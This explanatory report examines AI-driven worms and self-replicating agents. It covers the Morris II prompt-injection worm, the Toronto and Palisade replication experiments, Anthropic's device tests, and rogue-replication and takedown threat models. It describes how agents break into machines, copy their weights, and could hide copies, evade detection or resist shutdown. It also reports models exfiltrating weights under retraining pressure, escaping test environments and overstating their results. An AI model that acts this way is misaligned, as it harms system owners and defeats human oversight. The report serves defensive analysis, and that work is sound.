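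People who assess takedowns can have interests of their own. Damballa, a security company, supplied data for *Beheading Hydras*, and its chief technology officer publicly criticised takedowns led by Microsoft and other companies (Lemos, *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*, 2013). This doesn't invalidate the study. The researchers repeated part of the analysis with records from another source and got broadly similar results. For the Zeus takedown, however, the ratio for domains with a bad reputation fell from 3.9 to 1.0, so the amount that a takedown seems to have missed can depend heavily on whose records researchers use.

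## Worms driven by language models

QakBot and StealC returned after takedowns because people rebuilt them. Since 2024, researchers have built worms in which a language model performs some of the tasks that scripted malware leaves to its operator. Some are text that spreads from one AI application to another, and others are AI agents that break into computers and start copies of themselves there.

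### Prompts that copy themselves

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated Morris II, a worm that spreads between AI email assistants and is named after the Morris worm of 1988. These assistants search a person's old messages for relevant ones and give them to a language model, which drafts a reply. The attacker sends an email containing instructions for the model, including one to repeat the whole text in its answer. If the assistant later retrieves that email, the model copies the text into its reply, which carries it to another mailbox with another assistant. ClawWorm, from March 2026, also spreads as a prompt through AI applications.

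Just as macro viruses needed Microsoft Word to run, Morris II needs an application to pass its text to a model. But it is small, needs no computing power of its own and can misuse whatever access the assistant has. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* treats such worms as a separate problem from its own subject, because the model is mainly the attacker's target or means of transport and does not plan the attack.

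### The Toronto worm

For that paper, published in June 2026, Jonas Guan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Toronto, built a worm whose model does plan the attack. They tested it on an isolated network of 33 simulated computers, including office servers, workstations and smart devices. Every computer had at least one known flaw or common setup mistake, such as a default password. The researchers started one copy, left it alone for seven days and repeated the experiment 15 times.

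The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025 that fits on a single GPU, the type of processor that usually runs AI models. The model looked for other machines, identified the software each one ran, proposed a weakness and tried to exploit it. After gaining administrator control, it installed a new copy of the worm, which repeated the process. A harness, the software that connects a model to its tools, kept notes, supplied technical guidance for the current step and made the model abandon approaches that kept failing. Guan and colleagues think small models did badly in earlier hacking tests mainly because they lacked technical knowledge, which a harness can supply.

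| Stage | Average per run | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the weakness | 31.3 weaknesses | 82% of attempts |
| Gained administrator control | 23.1 of 33 machines | 44% of attempts |
| Started a new copy | 20.4 of 33 machines | 88% of machines it controlled |

About two-thirds of the failed break-ins came from faulty attack code, such as a misplaced quotation mark. Other copies could try the same machine again. If every attempt had an independent 44% chance, four attempts would succeed with a probability of

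1 − 0.56^4 ≈ 90%

About ten machines were still uncompromised after a week, so the failures must have been concentrated on the harder ones. The worm reached five generations of copies on average and seven in two of the 15 runs.

The researchers set up three more machines with flaws that became public in April and May 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm read public information about the flaws as it ran, including instructions for exploiting two of them, and 41 of 67 attempts succeeded. This shows that a worm can use new attack methods soon after somebody publishes them, without an update from its operator, but not that this model could have discovered the flaws itself.

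The worm was much slower than older ones. It took about five days to reach half of its 33 machines, while Code Red infected half of its targets in about seven hours. Each target required hundreds of requests to the model.

Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, consider a different danger, that of people using AI to write a destructive worm like WannaCry. They identify the main obstacle as obtaining "elite exploits", which are ways into widely used software that need no action from the user and give an attacker extensive control. WannaCry relied on one that had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Guan and colleagues argue instead that a worm does not need new flaws, because most real attacks use published flaws and careless configuration.

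The two positions are compatible because they concern different kinds of spread. An elite exploit opens a huge number of machines in the same way, so a worm can take them within hours. The Toronto worm works out a separate attack for each machine, which is slow but doesn't depend on such an exploit. A worm with both abilities would be more dangerous than a worm with only one. The median expert whom Halstead and Righetti surveyed expected AI to bring elite exploits within reach of many moderately skilled hackers in 2031. The survey had only about 20 respondents, and Halstead and Righetti consider its forecasts conservative now that Anthropic has developed Mythos, a model that is much better at writing exploits.

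### How weak machines borrow a model

An infected camera can't run the worm's model, so its copy of the worm sends what it has found to an infected machine with a GPU. The model there chooses the next step, and the camera carries it out. The camera can therefore attack machines that the GPU machine cannot reach directly. If one GPU machine goes offline, requests go to another. The GPU machines are a little like Sality's super peers.

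The main experiments tested only part of this. The researchers had 30 GPUs and ran several networks at once, so they used a shared pool of GPUs to answer every request, regardless of which machines the worm had captured. In a separate test with GPUs attached to the target machines, the worm installed and started its own model in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the worm may have spread faster in the main runs than it would in a real outbreak, where a single captured GPU might at first have to do the reasoning for every copy.

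Guan and colleagues propose monitoring networks for signs of the worm, such as one stolen password being used on many machines. They suggest that organisations use AI to search their own systems for weaknesses and to check patches faster. Organisations can also divide their networks into sections and require a fresh login for each connection, so that one infected machine gives access to few others. The test network had no such divisions, so every machine could reach every other. The worm's slow spread would also give defenders more time than they had against Slammer, though Guan and colleagues expect faster models to reduce that time.

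### Palisade's copying experiments

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research focused on moving the model itself. They built four web applications with no defences. Each had one simple flaw and held login details for the server it ran on. The agent had to find the flaw, take the login details, copy a model and its supporting software to the server, and start the model there. A run counted as a success only if the new copy answered requests. The table covers runs against the first application.

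| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success without refusals | Success in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

Only the two Qwen models, which are open-weight, copied themselves. The Claude and GPT models had no access to their own weights, so they installed the larger Qwen model instead. Their results therefore measure skill at hacking and installation, not self-copying.

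Opus 4 gained full control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. In the Toronto experiment, by contrast, break-ins failed more often than installations, partly because the researchers had written tools that handled most of the installation. The results therefore reflect the tools each team supplied as much as the models.

An outside expert quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the new element was the speed of improvement. Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 came out nine months apart.

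To test whether copies could make further copies, Air and colleagues rented four servers in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, each with a different security flaw. They gave Qwen3.6-27B a single prompt on the first server. It broke into the second and installed a copy of itself, which did the same to the third, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes each, and nobody intervened. The test shows that this kind of spread is possible, but not how often it would succeed. If every hop had the 33% success rate from the table, three in a row would succeed about 4% of the time.

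A worm doesn't need every attempt to succeed, however. Suppose each copy finds m suitable targets before somebody removes it and has a probability p of copying itself to each. The number of copies grows only if

p × m > 1

At a success rate of 33%, each copy has to find more than three suitable targets. In the tests with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 6% by the third hop, and at that rate each copy would need about 16 targets. Palisade's agents never had to find any, because the prompt named the next server. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside a laboratory is probably finding reachable, vulnerable servers with the right GPUs.

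### Anthropic's tests on small devices

Cheap devices are much easier to find than unguarded GPUs. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 12 October 2026) describes Anthropic's tests of whether small models could spread across TV boxes and other smart devices.

In one test, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on eight of nine types of unfamiliar hardware. In another, the researchers divided a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 among 15 Android TV boxes, which each had 4 gigabytes of memory and cost about $55. No single box could hold the model, but together they ran it at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second.

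That is slow even for a patient worm. If an attack took 300 replies of 500 tokens each, the boxes would need

300 × 500 ÷ 0.39 ≈ 385,000 seconds

or about four and a half days. A worm on such devices would have to work out an attack once and then reuse it on every similar device, much as Mirai did with its list of passwords.

The third test came closest to a worm. The researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices and told an agent on one of them to spread to the rest. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete the whole process. It reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them.

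Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, success at the setup task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. Such notes would let a worm's later copies avoid earlier mistakes without any change to the model, whereas Sality's copies all kept the same flaws.

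Zhou and Freeman forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 on these tests by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and that small self-copying models may be possible soon afterwards. They expect the number of devices infected by such a worm to double only every few days, but think it would be hard to shut down. The date is a rough estimate of when small models will succeed in a simplified test, and real devices would add further obstacles.

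### What the tests left out

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiment was "engineered to succeed". Nolan reports that Kurtzer pointed out that the researchers' own software launched the agents, that the agents had instructions to spread and that the target machines required no login. The Dispute Index adds that the model directing the copying ran on a separate server, because the imitation devices were too small to run it.

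Anthropic acknowledges the missing login in its report and treats the result as an upper bound on success in the real world. The separate server is a more serious gap, because the model that ran on the TV boxes was not the one that directed the copying. No single test therefore showed a model both running on cheap devices and spreading from them. A small home experiment illustrates the difficulty. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 1-billion-parameter model on a cheap home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory and gave it three devices to control, and the model switched on a garage light that did not exist.

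All the targets in the Toronto and Palisade experiments were vulnerable by design, and neither network had antivirus software or anyone trying to stop the attack. On a real network, a worm would spend much of its time on machines it could not enter, and each failed attempt would use computing power and might raise an alarm. The experiments therefore measure how well models attack passive targets and are weak evidence about how long a worm would last against a working security team.

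The worms were also conspicuous. Transferring the larger Qwen model's 119 gigabytes would take about 16 minutes on a one-gigabit connection and about 13 hours on a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits per second. A GPU that suddenly becomes busy could also reveal an infection. Air and colleagues reply that large transfers and busy GPUs are normal at companies that work with AI. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while organisations typically take about ten days to detect an intrusion. But the ten-day figure comes from intrusions by people, many of whom were trying to stay hidden. An agent that scans a network and moves a hundred gigabytes might be detected sooner.

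The Toronto worm's creators deliberately left out features for hiding it, and they warn that a criminal could add them. The experiment can't show how much such features would help, since nobody was looking for the worm.

### Ability and inclination

People told every one of these agents to spread, so the experiments are more direct evidence of what a criminal could do with a model than of what a model would do by itself.

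Some agents chose their own methods. Several times, the Toronto worm rewrote its own code to get past security controls on a machine, although its instructions did not include improving itself. A few of Palisade's agents downloaded the model from a public website instead of copying it from the first server. In both cases, the agents were pursuing a goal that people had given them.

The refusals in Palisade's tests are some evidence of the models' inclinations, but they don't show that those inclinations are stable. The larger Qwen model refused 62% of the time against the first application, never against the second, and 78% of the time in the third round. Describing the task differently could also change whether a model refuses. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it not to refuse.

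Other researchers have tested whether models try to copy themselves without being told to. Air and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which more than half of the models tested tried to do so when they were under pressure to keep a service running and had access to the necessary computers. In a 2024 study, Greenblatt and colleagues trained Claude 3 Opus on documents that described plans to retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then took opportunities to copy its weights out of its developer's control in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in a control condition.

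These situations gave the model a reason to copy itself, so the results are weak evidence of how often a model would try in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute had seen no spontaneous attempts, but it measured a rise in replication ability from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Evidence that models are inclined to copy themselves still comes mainly from contrived tests, but a worm doesn't require that inclination if even one person is willing to instruct a model to spread.

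### Outside the laboratory

The worms in these experiments ran on machines the researchers controlled. In their October report, which Saxton quotes, Zhou and Freeman wrote, "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator."

Real incidents have involved some of the abilities such a worm would need. Guan and colleagues cite a spying campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in 2025, in which attackers used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to do 80% to 90% of the work. People made four to six important decisions in each attack, and the model ran on Anthropic's service rather than on the victims' machines. Anthropic's Mythos model later found and exploited real flaws and escaped from an isolated test environment, but it did not copy its weights. According to Live Science, scientists linked to the Chinese company Alibaba reported in December 2025 that an experimental agent had left its test environment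 and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

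## Where AI agents would be harder or easier to remove than scripted malware

The AI worms in the Toronto and Palisade experiments spread across machines that nobody was defending. On real networks, defenders usually look for a mistake in the malware's design and build their takedown around it. In scripted malware, the mistake stays until a person corrects it, whereas an AI agent might correct it without help. However, an AI agent would also have weaknesses that earlier worms did not.

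### A flaw left in place for 18 years

Sality's operator could not update its networking code, so in 2026 CrowdStrike could still use a weakness that Rossow and colleagues had described in 2013. An agent that could read their paper and rewrite its own networking code would have had 13 years to fix the weakness.

The Toronto worm has already made such changes on a small scale to get past security controls. Kelihos's operator could update nearly his whole botnet within a day, so malware with a working update system can spread a repair quickly.

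Sality had no such system for its networking code, and an agent would not have one just because it was intelligent. Before its copies spread, the agent would have to give them a way to replace their networking code. Even then, a copy whose peer list contained only sinkholes would probably never receive the new code.

Changing the code is also risky for the agent. In their 2026 report on highly autonomous cyber-capable agents (HACCAs), Ee and colleagues point out that a change made during an operation may not work as intended and could expose the agent. They expect many operators to test new versions in a controlled setting first. A rogue agent would need spare machines to do the same.

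The copies would also need a rule about who may issue updates. If every copy held the signing key, defenders who captured one could send orders to all the others, much as somebody with Mozi's key shut down that botnet. If only one copy held the key, the network could not be updated after losing that copy. Ee and colleagues describe networks in which the copies vote on updates instead. But if a majority could approve an update and the copies could not recognise impostors, defenders could take over a network of 1,000 copies by adding slightly more than 1,000 false ones.

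### Entry and command

An agent can look for a different weakness on each machine, as the Toronto worm did, so a single patch would be less effective against it than against older worms.

This ability may be limited because, as Rohlf argued, attackers usually can't examine a remote system closely enough to find an unknown flaw and exploit it reliably. They often turn to phishing or insiders instead. His argument is weaker for publicly known flaws, like those the Toronto worm used. An agent could also use phishing and stolen passwords.

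An AI agent that chooses an attack for each machine uses computing time, which defenders can waste with decoys. Ee and colleagues cite an experiment in which AI attackers used about 90% of their commands on decoys. The Slammer worm also sent attacks to addresses with no vulnerable machine, but each attempt took only one small packet, whereas an agent may need hundreds of requests to its model before it gives up on a target.

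A takedown that cuts bots off from their operator would be less effective against a copy of an agent that has its own model. The copy could keep pursuing its goal without orders, as the Toronto worm did for a week. Redirecting the copy's messages to a sinkhole would help defenders find it but might not stop it.

Many infected machines would be too weak to hold a model, however, and would depend on a machine with a GPU. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, describes a way to calculate whether an infection can spread through two kinds of machine that infect each other. Suppose that before anyone cleans it, each infected GPU server leads to 0.5 new infected servers and 3 infected small devices. Each small device leads to 0.2 servers and 0.5 other small devices. Neither group could sustain the infection alone, because 0.5 is less than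 one. Together, their long-run growth factor per generation is

0.5 + √(3 × 0.2) ≈ 1.27

so the infection grows by about 27% each generation. If defenders block most connections from small devices to GPU servers and reduce 0.2 to 0.05, the factor becomes

0.5 + √(3 × 0.05) ≈ 0.89

and the infection dies out, even if cleaning is no faster than before. In Matsuoka's own example, isolating agents and stopping the infection from persisting in their stored data reduced the factor from 1.092 to 0.381. These are invented numbers, but they show why defenders would not have to clean every camera to stop a worm that also needs servers.

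### Variation and concealment

Defenders often connect separate attacks by finding the same code in each. Shared code revealed the link between Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, and two spying programs, Duqu and Flame. An agent could write new tools for each victim, which would make such links harder to find.

Some features of an AI agent would be harder to vary than others. Each copy would still have to log in to machines, move files and run a model, and defenders can monitor all three. Copies would also usually share the same weights. Malware that used language models to disguise itself had reached few victims by late 2026, so there is little field evidence that such disguises defeat modern security software.

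An agent could also adjust its behaviour to the risk of discovery. Code Red kept searching for victims no matter how much attention it attracted, but an agent that noticed an investigation could stop. None of the main laboratory worms faced an active defender, so it is unknown how well current models would recognise an investigation or how often they would stop unnecessarily.

Ee and colleagues suggest that an agent might instead accept discovery and treat each hijacked cloud account as disposable, running on dozens or hundreds of accounts and replacing those it lost. Cutwail's operators similarly replaced bots in their spam botnet as mail providers blocked them. This approach requires less stealth but more upkeep.

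### Upkeep and the espionage campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) provides the best evidence that AI can take over an operator's work. In September 2025 Anthropic detected attackers, probably sponsored by the Chinese state, using Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The attackers got into a few of these organisations.

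The attackers told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a legitimate security company. Claude then searched for weaknesses, wrote attack code, collected passwords and sorted stolen data, doing 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers chose the targets and approved important steps, such as moving from searching a network to attacking it.

If people did 10% to 20% of the work, the same staff could in principle run five to ten times as many attacks. But Anthropic found that Claude often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results. Models have improved since, but an agent without an operator would have to catch such errors itself.

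The campaign is also weaker evidence about upkeep than the 80% to 90% figure suggests, because that figure covers the attacks and not the work of keeping the operation supplied with accounts and money. Claude ran on Anthropic's servers, and over about ten days Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, warned affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers lost access to the model without anyone having to search their own machines.

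Much of the routine work at Conti should suit an agent because the results are easy to check. A tester can see whether antivirus software flags a file, and an administrator can see whether a server responds. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured the length of task that models complete half the time, with length defined as the time a skilled person would need. Public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Repairing a protocol or rebuilding a set of servers could plausibly take a skilled person about that long.

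Models did worse at work that requires judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are very different from running a botnet, but a botnet operator also has to make judgements, such as whether a new business partner is an undercover police officer, and may not learn that one was wrong until after an arrest.

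A 50% success rate is also a low standard for tasks where one failure can end the operation. An agent can retry a failed server installation, but it can't take back a message that revealed its location. Ee and colleagues note that GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, could complete software tasks about six and a half hours long 50% of the time, but only 55-minute tasks 80% of the time.

### A forecast based on slower progress

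Ee and colleagues estimated that agents able to run whole hacking campaigns might become feasible between 2028 and 2030. They took a month of skilled work, about 192 hours, as a rough threshold. For software tasks, they started from GPT-5.2's 6.57 hours and assumed that the length doubled every seven months:

7 × log₂(192/6.57) ≈ 34 months

which gives late 2028. The 2030 date came from hacking tasks, where they started from a lower figure and assumed a doubling every eight months.

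By November 2026 Kinniment and colleagues had measured a doubling time of about 3.6 months on largely software tasks. Starting from their 27 hours, the same calculation becomes

3.6 × log₂(192/27) ≈ 10 months

or about September 2027. Even at the old rate of seven months, the threshold would arrive in mid-2028. *METR Time Horizons*, an earlier analysis, had described the faster pace as about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure does not yet show such a slowdown.

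The new calculation replaces only the software estimate and does not show that hacking ability is doubling as quickly. Ee and colleagues warn that a complete agent would become possible only once the slowest of the necessary abilities had developed. The task lists do not cover some of these abilities well, including long-term secrecy and coordination between copies.

### Recovery after a takedown

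Emotet could return after its takedown because people who were still free had the code and knew how to use it. Any surviving copy of an AI agent would have the same skills as the copies defenders had deleted, provided it still had its weights and tools. Arresting people would not remove those skills, and the copy would not need to recruit staff.

Ee and colleagues suggest that an agent might store inactive copies that start only after defenders destroy the active ones. Inactive copies use no processing power, so defenders would have to find them by searching storage. But each copy needs a machine that stays available and something to start it. A copy on a rented server also disappears if nobody pays the bill.

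Matsuoka warns that organisations may reinstall harmful instructions when they restore a compromised agent's memory from a backup. Similarly, if defenders altered a rogue agent's notes before it saved them, restoring the saved copy could bring back those changes along with the agent's abilities.

No published experiment has tested whether an agent can rebuild its network after a real takedown. The table compares what defenders exploited in scripted malware with what an agent might change.

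| Function | What defenders exploited | What an agent might do | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | Fixed methods of attack | Choose a method for each machine | Laboratory tests on vulnerable machines |
| Command | Bots' need for orders | Continue alone if it has a model | A week-long laboratory test |
| Variation | Repeated code and behaviour | Write new tools | Mostly prototypes |
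| Concealment | Constant, noisy activity | Adjust to the risk of discovery | Little or none against active defenders |
| Upkeep | Dependence on people | Do routine work itself | An espionage campaign and tests of task length |
| Recovery | Loss of servers and staff | Rebuild from one surviving copy | None after a real takedown |

### What an agent has to carry and pay for

The same copy that makes recovery easier is also very large. A model with 27 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits (2 bytes) per parameter, takes up

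27 billion × 2 bytes = 54 billion bytes

or 54 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, copying it takes

54 billion × 8 ÷ 100 million = 4,320 seconds

or 72 minutes. Slammer fitted in a single packet of about 400 bytes, which the same connection could send in 32 millionths of a second. The model is 135 million times as large. Storing each parameter in 4 bits would reduce the transfer to 18 minutes, possibly at some cost to the model's abilities.

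An agent based on an open-weight model could download the weights again from a public site instead of carrying them. Ee and colleagues calculate that the agent's software, notes and any small adjustments to the model might then take up only megabytes. Backups would then be much easier to hide. But the agent could not run until it had downloaded the model and found hardware for it, so the download would give defenders another chance to notice the agent.

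A copy that used a commercial model could stay small permanently, but the provider could cut it off, as Anthropic did with the spies.

The most capable agents would need many processors. Ee and colleagues expect an initial setup for the first HACCAs to use tens to hundreds of data-centre GPUs. If renting one costs $2 an hour, 100 of them cost

100 × $2 × 24 = $4,800 a day

or $144,000 for 30 days. That is close to the monthly salary budget of $146,294 that a Conti manager drew up for 81 people. An agent might replace much of a criminal gang's staff and still have a similar bill to pay.

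Money would be an obstacle, but one an agent could overcome. Rohlf thought an agent could earn enough to keep running through legal online work, such as programming or reporting software flaws for rewards, though not enough to train new models. He put the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, which would pay for those 100 GPUs for nearly three years. He added that crime on this scale would attract the attention of police and security researchers.

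The agent would then have to spend the money without revealing itself. Banks and large cloud companies check customers' identities, and an agent has no legal identity of its own. It could use stolen accounts, less strict sellers or human helpers, but owners can cancel stolen accounts, and helpers can keep the money or talk to the police.

These limits may weaken over time. Ee and colleagues report that a single gaming GPU can usually run a model as good as the best ones from 6 to 12 months earlier. An agent might therefore be able to do the same work on cheaper hardware each year, but that work might no longer be enough if defenders have also improved.

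### One flaw shared by every copy

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a message makes one copy reveal its location, the same message may work on thousands of others. Matsuoka calls this correlated exposure and treats it as a danger for companies that run the same agent on many computers. It would be as much of a problem for a rogue agent. Defenders could look for flaws in how the model reads and reasons, as well as flaws in the agent's protocol.

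Ordinary bots ignore text that isn't part of their protocol. An agent decides what to do next by reading web pages, files and error messages, any of which can contain instructions. Defenders could leave a document where the agent was likely to find it, with instructions that send the agent to a decoy or make it stop. Criminals could use the same method to take over the agent.

Ee and colleagues regard this defence as speculative. Defenders usually need hundreds or thousands of attempts to find a message that reliably works, but they may meet an agent only briefly, and they have to guess what it will read. If the agent runs on an open-weight model, defenders can download the same model and practise on their own copy, though the agent might use a modified version or filter what it reads.

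An agent's goals might also change as its copies made further copies. Scripted malware normally reproduces its instructions exactly. Copies of an agent can have identical weights but still behave differently because each has its own notes and experiences. Suppose each generation has a 99% chance of passing on the original goal unchanged. After 100 generations, the share of lines of descent that still have it is

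0.99^100 ≈ 37%

An agent could prevent some of this by copying its instructions word for word, but the copies would still have to interpret them in new situations. Ee and colleagues argue that an agent would have to resist such drift to be a lasting threat. They are unsure whether drift would make it more or less dangerous. Copies that stopped trying to spread would die out, while any that tried harder might become a larger share of the population.

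Finally, the copies would have to recognise one another to cooperate. They might share plans, money and passwords, so an infiltrator posing as a copy could learn much more than a fake peer in a botnet. Copies that trusted no one could avoid infiltration, but they might duplicate work on the same targets or attack one another. Ee and colleagues regard preventing this interference as an unsolved problem even for agents with the same owner.

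### Whether authorities could shut down a rogue population

METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, published in 2024, argued that authorities would find it impractical to shut down most rogue agents if the agents had set up hidden clusters of AI processors. It reached no consensus on how large a population of rogue agents could become. The shutdown argument depends on the agents first obtaining those clusters, which no agent is known to have done.

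Supporters of this view point out that GPUs are already widespread and that many sellers ask buyers few questions. Agents could divide themselves into separate groups, each with its own servers, money and security methods, so that finding one did not expose the others. Suppose there are 100 such groups and authorities have an independent 95% chance of finding each. The chance of finding all of them is

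0.95^100 ≈ 0.6%

On average, five groups would remain, so complete removal is much harder than reducing the population. The five would not necessarily be able to take over the world or obtain a large share of its processors.

The calculation also depends on the groups being independent. If they all ran the same model and made the same mistake, one discovery could expose every group. To avoid this, the agents would have to use different models or develop different habits, which would make cooperation harder.

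Some critics of METR's view emphasise that more activity makes agents easier to detect. A large population of agents would need to earn more, rent more processors and send more messages. Authorities might not be able to stop all the crimes that fund it, but they could make computing power harder to buy. A small population could avoid this attention but would have fewer resources for improving itself or causing harm. The quiet botnets that lasted for years also had to choose between avoiding attention and gaining resources.

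In one of their scenarios, Ee and colleagues expect a middle outcome in which rogue agents become the "roaches of the internet", taking over poorly protected computers while constant pressure from authorities keeps their numbers stable. The researchers add that such a population might never sustain itself if little computing power were available or other agents competed for it.

AI agents could be harder to remove if, for example, a new training method let them learn efficiently from experience and improve without the resources of a large AI company. They might then acquire more computers, use those to improve further, and outpace defenders. However, legitimate companies could use the same method with far more hardware, so the agents would not necessarily stay ahead.

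An AI agent could also be harder to remove if a government or corrupt officials protected it. Police cannot easily seize servers in a country whose government refuses to help. The agent might offer money or stolen information in return for a safe place to run its servers, as criminal groups in Myanmar pay local militias to protect online scam centres. Ee and colleagues consider this highly speculative, because the agent would need strong negotiating skills and its hosts might try to copy or control it instead.

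Rohlf was more confident in ordinary security, arguing that developers can confine agents with the same well-tested methods that isolate web pages and phone apps from the rest of a device. These methods can prevent an escape, but they help little once a copy is running on a computer its owner controls or someone has released it deliberately.

In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) are less confident, calling firewalls and malware detection essential but possibly insufficient. They think containment may fail if an AI system gains control of substantial resources before anyone notices. They also found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Investigators can spend months preparing a botnet takedown, but a similar delay could make an AI agent harder to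 remove if it were growing or repairing its weaknesses. Acting too early could also fail, because a partial takedown might show the agent what to change.

### Whether defenders gain as much from AI

Defenders can use AI to repair their software, just as an agent can repair its own. Rohlf predicted in 2024 that defenders would gain significantly from AI and attackers only marginally. Ee and colleagues think AI could favour defenders in the long run, but expect attackers to benefit first. Attackers can use unreliable tools and try again after a failure, while a hospital can't risk an automatic repair that disables its computers.

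By late 2026, AI was helping defenders find far more flaws than before. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 in October alone, more than in any earlier full year, and that the company credited language models for the high number. Customers still had to install the fixes.

Repairs were slower elsewhere. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026) describes a review of Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI. The security company VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, so only about 4% of the total were marked as fixed. Some reports were probably too recent for a repair, and a flaw can be fixed before anyone updates the list, but finding flaws had become faster than dealing with them.

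A patch protects a machine only once it is installed, which can take months in a factory and may never happen on a home router. An agent could read a newly published patch, work out which flaw it fixes, and attack machines that don't have it yet. Finding flaws faster therefore helps defenders most when their software updates automatically.

For a rogue AI, the security of machines with powerful GPUs matters more than the security of the average machine. Owners of such machines are more likely to employ security staff than the owner of an infected TV box is. But Ee and colleagues single out universities and national laboratories as possible targets because they have a lot of computing power and often weaker security than companies. They also think stealing cloud customers' passwords may be one of the easiest ways to obtain computing power. Fixing software flaws would not stop that, because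 a cloud provider's computers can accept a stolen password even when they work as intended.
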